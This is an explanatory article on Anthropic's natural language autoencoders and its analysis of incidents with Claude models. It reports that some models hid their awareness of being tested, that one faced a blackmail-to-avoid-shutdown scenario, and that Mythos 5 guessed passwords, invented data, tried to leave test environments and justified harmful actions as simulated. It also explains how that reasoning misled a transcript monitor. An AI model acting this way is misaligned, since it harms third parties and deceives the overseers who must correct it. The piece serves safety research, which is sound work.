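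Unlike an SAE, whose features researchers have to interpret, an NLA turns an activation vector into a few short paragraphs of text. It consists of two models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser $V$ receives an activation vector $h$ in place of a token in a fixed prompt and writes a description $z$. The reconstructor $R$ reads only that description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training minimises the average error

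$$\mathcal L = \mathbb E_h\,\mathbb E_{z\sim V(\cdot\mid h)}\big[\lVert h-R(z)\rVert_2^2\big]$$

The reconstructor learns directly from its errors. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement, with higher rewards for descriptions that lead to a better reconstruction.

Before this stage, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train both models on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. Without those summaries, some early runs produced garbled text even as their reconstructions improved. The finished NLAs explain 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations, compared with 30% to 40% after training on the summaries alone.

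This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable. The two models could develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of one, because paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse.

False details are a bigger problem. Given a text about Korean historical records, an NLA named a specific chronicle that the text didn't mention. Training may reward some of these errors, because deleting false but related claims from a description hurt the reconstruction more than deleting unrelated false ones. Presumably a related claim still points the reconstructor towards the right topic. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

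General themes in the verbaliser's explanations are more reliable than specific details, and claims that recur at several token positions are more likely to be true. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could establish this only for claims about the text, because they had no way to check claims about what the model was thinking. The verbaliser is also a full language model, so it could infer something plausible that the activation doesn't contain.

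### Unspoken suspicion of a test

Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions mentioned the language long before the model used it, which suggested that the model had guessed the user's native language from weak cues. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in the original language, and they then found such examples in the data. The descriptions were useful even if some details were wrong, because the training data provided independent evidence.

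The audit also suggested that Opus 4.6 often recognised tests without saying so. In one scenario, the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. It declined, and its reasoning didn't mention a test, but the NLA produced the description "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions at 50 random tokens of each response and counted the response as test-aware if any description indicated that the model was aware of a test. This method flagged 4% of transcripts from ordinary coding work inside Anthropic. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned a test in its written output.

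Nobody can observe the model's belief directly, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed when the belief should change. Rewriting prompts to make them more realistic lowered the measured awareness or left it the same on all 11 evaluations, though several of the differences were within the noise. Steering the model towards a representation of being tested raised the measure, and steering away from it lowered the measure. The rewritten prompts are better evidence about beliefs that arise naturally, because the steering result mainly shows that an NLA can detect a representation that researchers have inserted.

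The measure can also miss awareness. In the blackmail test, it detected less awareness than the model expressed in writing, even at tokens next to the written suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using it to compare evaluations, not to estimate how strongly a model believes it is being tested.

They also tested whether descriptions are causally connected to behaviour. They edited a description, converted the original and edited versions into vectors, and steered the model along the difference $R(z_{\text{edited}})-R(z_{\text{original}})$. Changing "rabbit" and related words to "mouse" in a description of a planned rhyme changed the rhyme about half the time. This supports that description, but it doesn't validate claims about suspicion or deception.

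### What the activations added to the incidents

For Mythos 5, Anthropic examined 234 actions in which the written reasoning called the environment simulated. NLA descriptions indicated that the environment was real at 44 of these actions (19%). A second tool, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the typical activation before a given word. Words of doubt such as "perhaps" scored highly at 11.6% of token positions in sentences describing the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2% in matched text.

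Both results suggest that the model had doubts it didn't write down, but the evidence is weak. The assessment gives no comparable NLA rate for systems that were really simulated. The verbaliser may also have made its own judgement. It starts as a copy of the model and sees one activation rather than the whole transcript, much like the fresh copies that judged most of the outputs to be real.

Anthropic also looked for signs that the models were justifying a decision they had already made. It found consistent signs of this in 4% of the answers where Mythos 5 said its actions were harmless. For the internal model, it found such signs at one point in the original transcript and in 10 of 210 answers where the model said it would not attack a real target but carried on anyway. It found none in the answers where the model acknowledged that the target was real and stopped. This difference makes the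 signal more credible, but Anthropic notes that a phrase such as "building a justification" may just describe what the answer says.

The activation readings agree with the other methods for Mythos 5 and the internal model, but they add little certainty. Anthropic calls them inconclusive on their own. It reports no readings for Opus 4.7 and no experiment that changed the relevant activations during the incidents. A feature can match a behaviour without controlling it, so even a real representation of doubt might not have affected what the model did.

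### Which changes followed from the diagnosis

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from 31 August, had already named two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions. The September assessment calls them biased reasoning and recklessness. Many of Anthropic's changes would have made sense without this diagnosis. These include better isolation of test environments, monitors that stop a model from leaving them, and stricter requirements for outside partners.

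The diagnosis influenced testing more clearly. Anthropic had never tested models on a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. It has since added this scenario to its pre-release tests, along with other tasks that a model can't complete without crossing a boundary.

It also exposed a flaw in monitoring. One of Anthropic's monitors, a Claude model that reviews transcripts after the fact, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning from the transcript, the monitor flagged about 50%. The reasoning's claim that everything was simulated had misled the monitor too. Hiding the reasoning isn't a complete solution, though. The monitor probably caught the internal model only because that model had written about the harm it caused. Anthropic plans to make the monitor more robust and is running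 another one aimed at such incidents in the meantime.

Anthropic had less success finding a cause in training. It found mild forms of biased reasoning in about 2% to 4% of training episodes, but these didn't become more common as training progressed. It also found computer tasks that had no valid solution. In some of them, Mythos 5 guessed passwords or invented data and justified this by writing that the website was simulated. Anthropic has fixed or removed many of these tasks, mostly because of routine monitoring.

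The strongest evidence for a mitigation comes from training on impossible tasks where the model earns a reward only if it accepts failure. Anthropic had trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few such tasks but released a version without them. Employees found the released version more usable, and there was weak evidence that the tasks made the model lazy. Anthropic now considers that choice a mistake. It later trained an intermediate version of Mythos 5 on a wider range of these tasks, and the average score for biased reasoning fell from 5.2 to 2.8 on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). The released model scored 4.1, but its training also penalised unnecessary questions to the user, so the tasks may not explain the whole difference.

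Anthropic doesn't attribute any of these changes to the activation readings. An earlier finding from the activations also didn't prevent the problem. Before the disclosures, Anthropic reported in its system card for Mythos 5 that the model sometimes took reckless actions and that its internal activity indicated awareness of wrongdoing. But Anthropic did not expect incidents this severe based on its pre-release tests.

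### Better training or a recognised test

Anthropic compared its models in simulated exercises based on the incidents. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. But the newer models did no better than some older ones, since Opus 4.6 had a rate of 21% and Opus 4.7 had 22%. On another test, which measured attempts to leave the test environment, the newer models did better than both Mythos 5 and the three oldest models. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave and Opus 5 had a rate of 15%, while the other four models had rates of 48% to 70%.

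Anthropic was not closely tracking biased reasoning when it trained the newer models, and it thinks the improvement came from changes made for other reasons. These results therefore don't show that the diagnosis led to a fix.

Better training may not fully explain why newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree on whether newer models improved because of training or because they were aware of being evaluated. In its September assessment, Anthropic favours better training environments as the cause, but warns that results from simulations may not carry over to the real world.

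Awareness of a test can distort such results. A model may behave better than it would in ordinary use if it suspects someone is judging its conduct, or worse if it thinks its targets are simulated and so sees no one to harm. In Anthropic's simulations, the newer models took severely harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated. They reached this conclusion less often than Mythos 5 and were less likely to cause harm when they did. This supports Anthropic's explanation, but it relies on the models' written reasoning, which may leave out a suspicion that affected their behaviour.

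Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This would prevent evaluators from dismissing bad results too easily, but they still wouldn't know whether good results would hold outside a test.

More realistic tests can reduce the uncertainty. For its evaluations, AISI built a simulation of a coding agent working inside an AI company. Models considered that they might be in a test much less often there than with Anthropic's public testing tool. Anthropic's reruns of the incident transcripts also help because the transcripts contain evidence from the real internet. At the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Opus 5 declined to continue in every run and Mythos 5.1 declined in about 85%. On the internal model's transcript, Opus 5 almost never declined, while Mythos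 5.1 declined in about 75% of runs. In these reruns, the models were responding to another model's earlier actions, which may be easier to reject than their own.

Researchers could test the competing explanations more directly with the methods from the Opus 4.6 audit, by steering Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 away from the representation of being tested and repeating the simulated exercises. If this made harmful actions more common, and steering with the same strength in random directions did not, recognition of the test would probably explain part of the improvement. The September assessment includes neither this experiment nor NLA readings for the two newer models.
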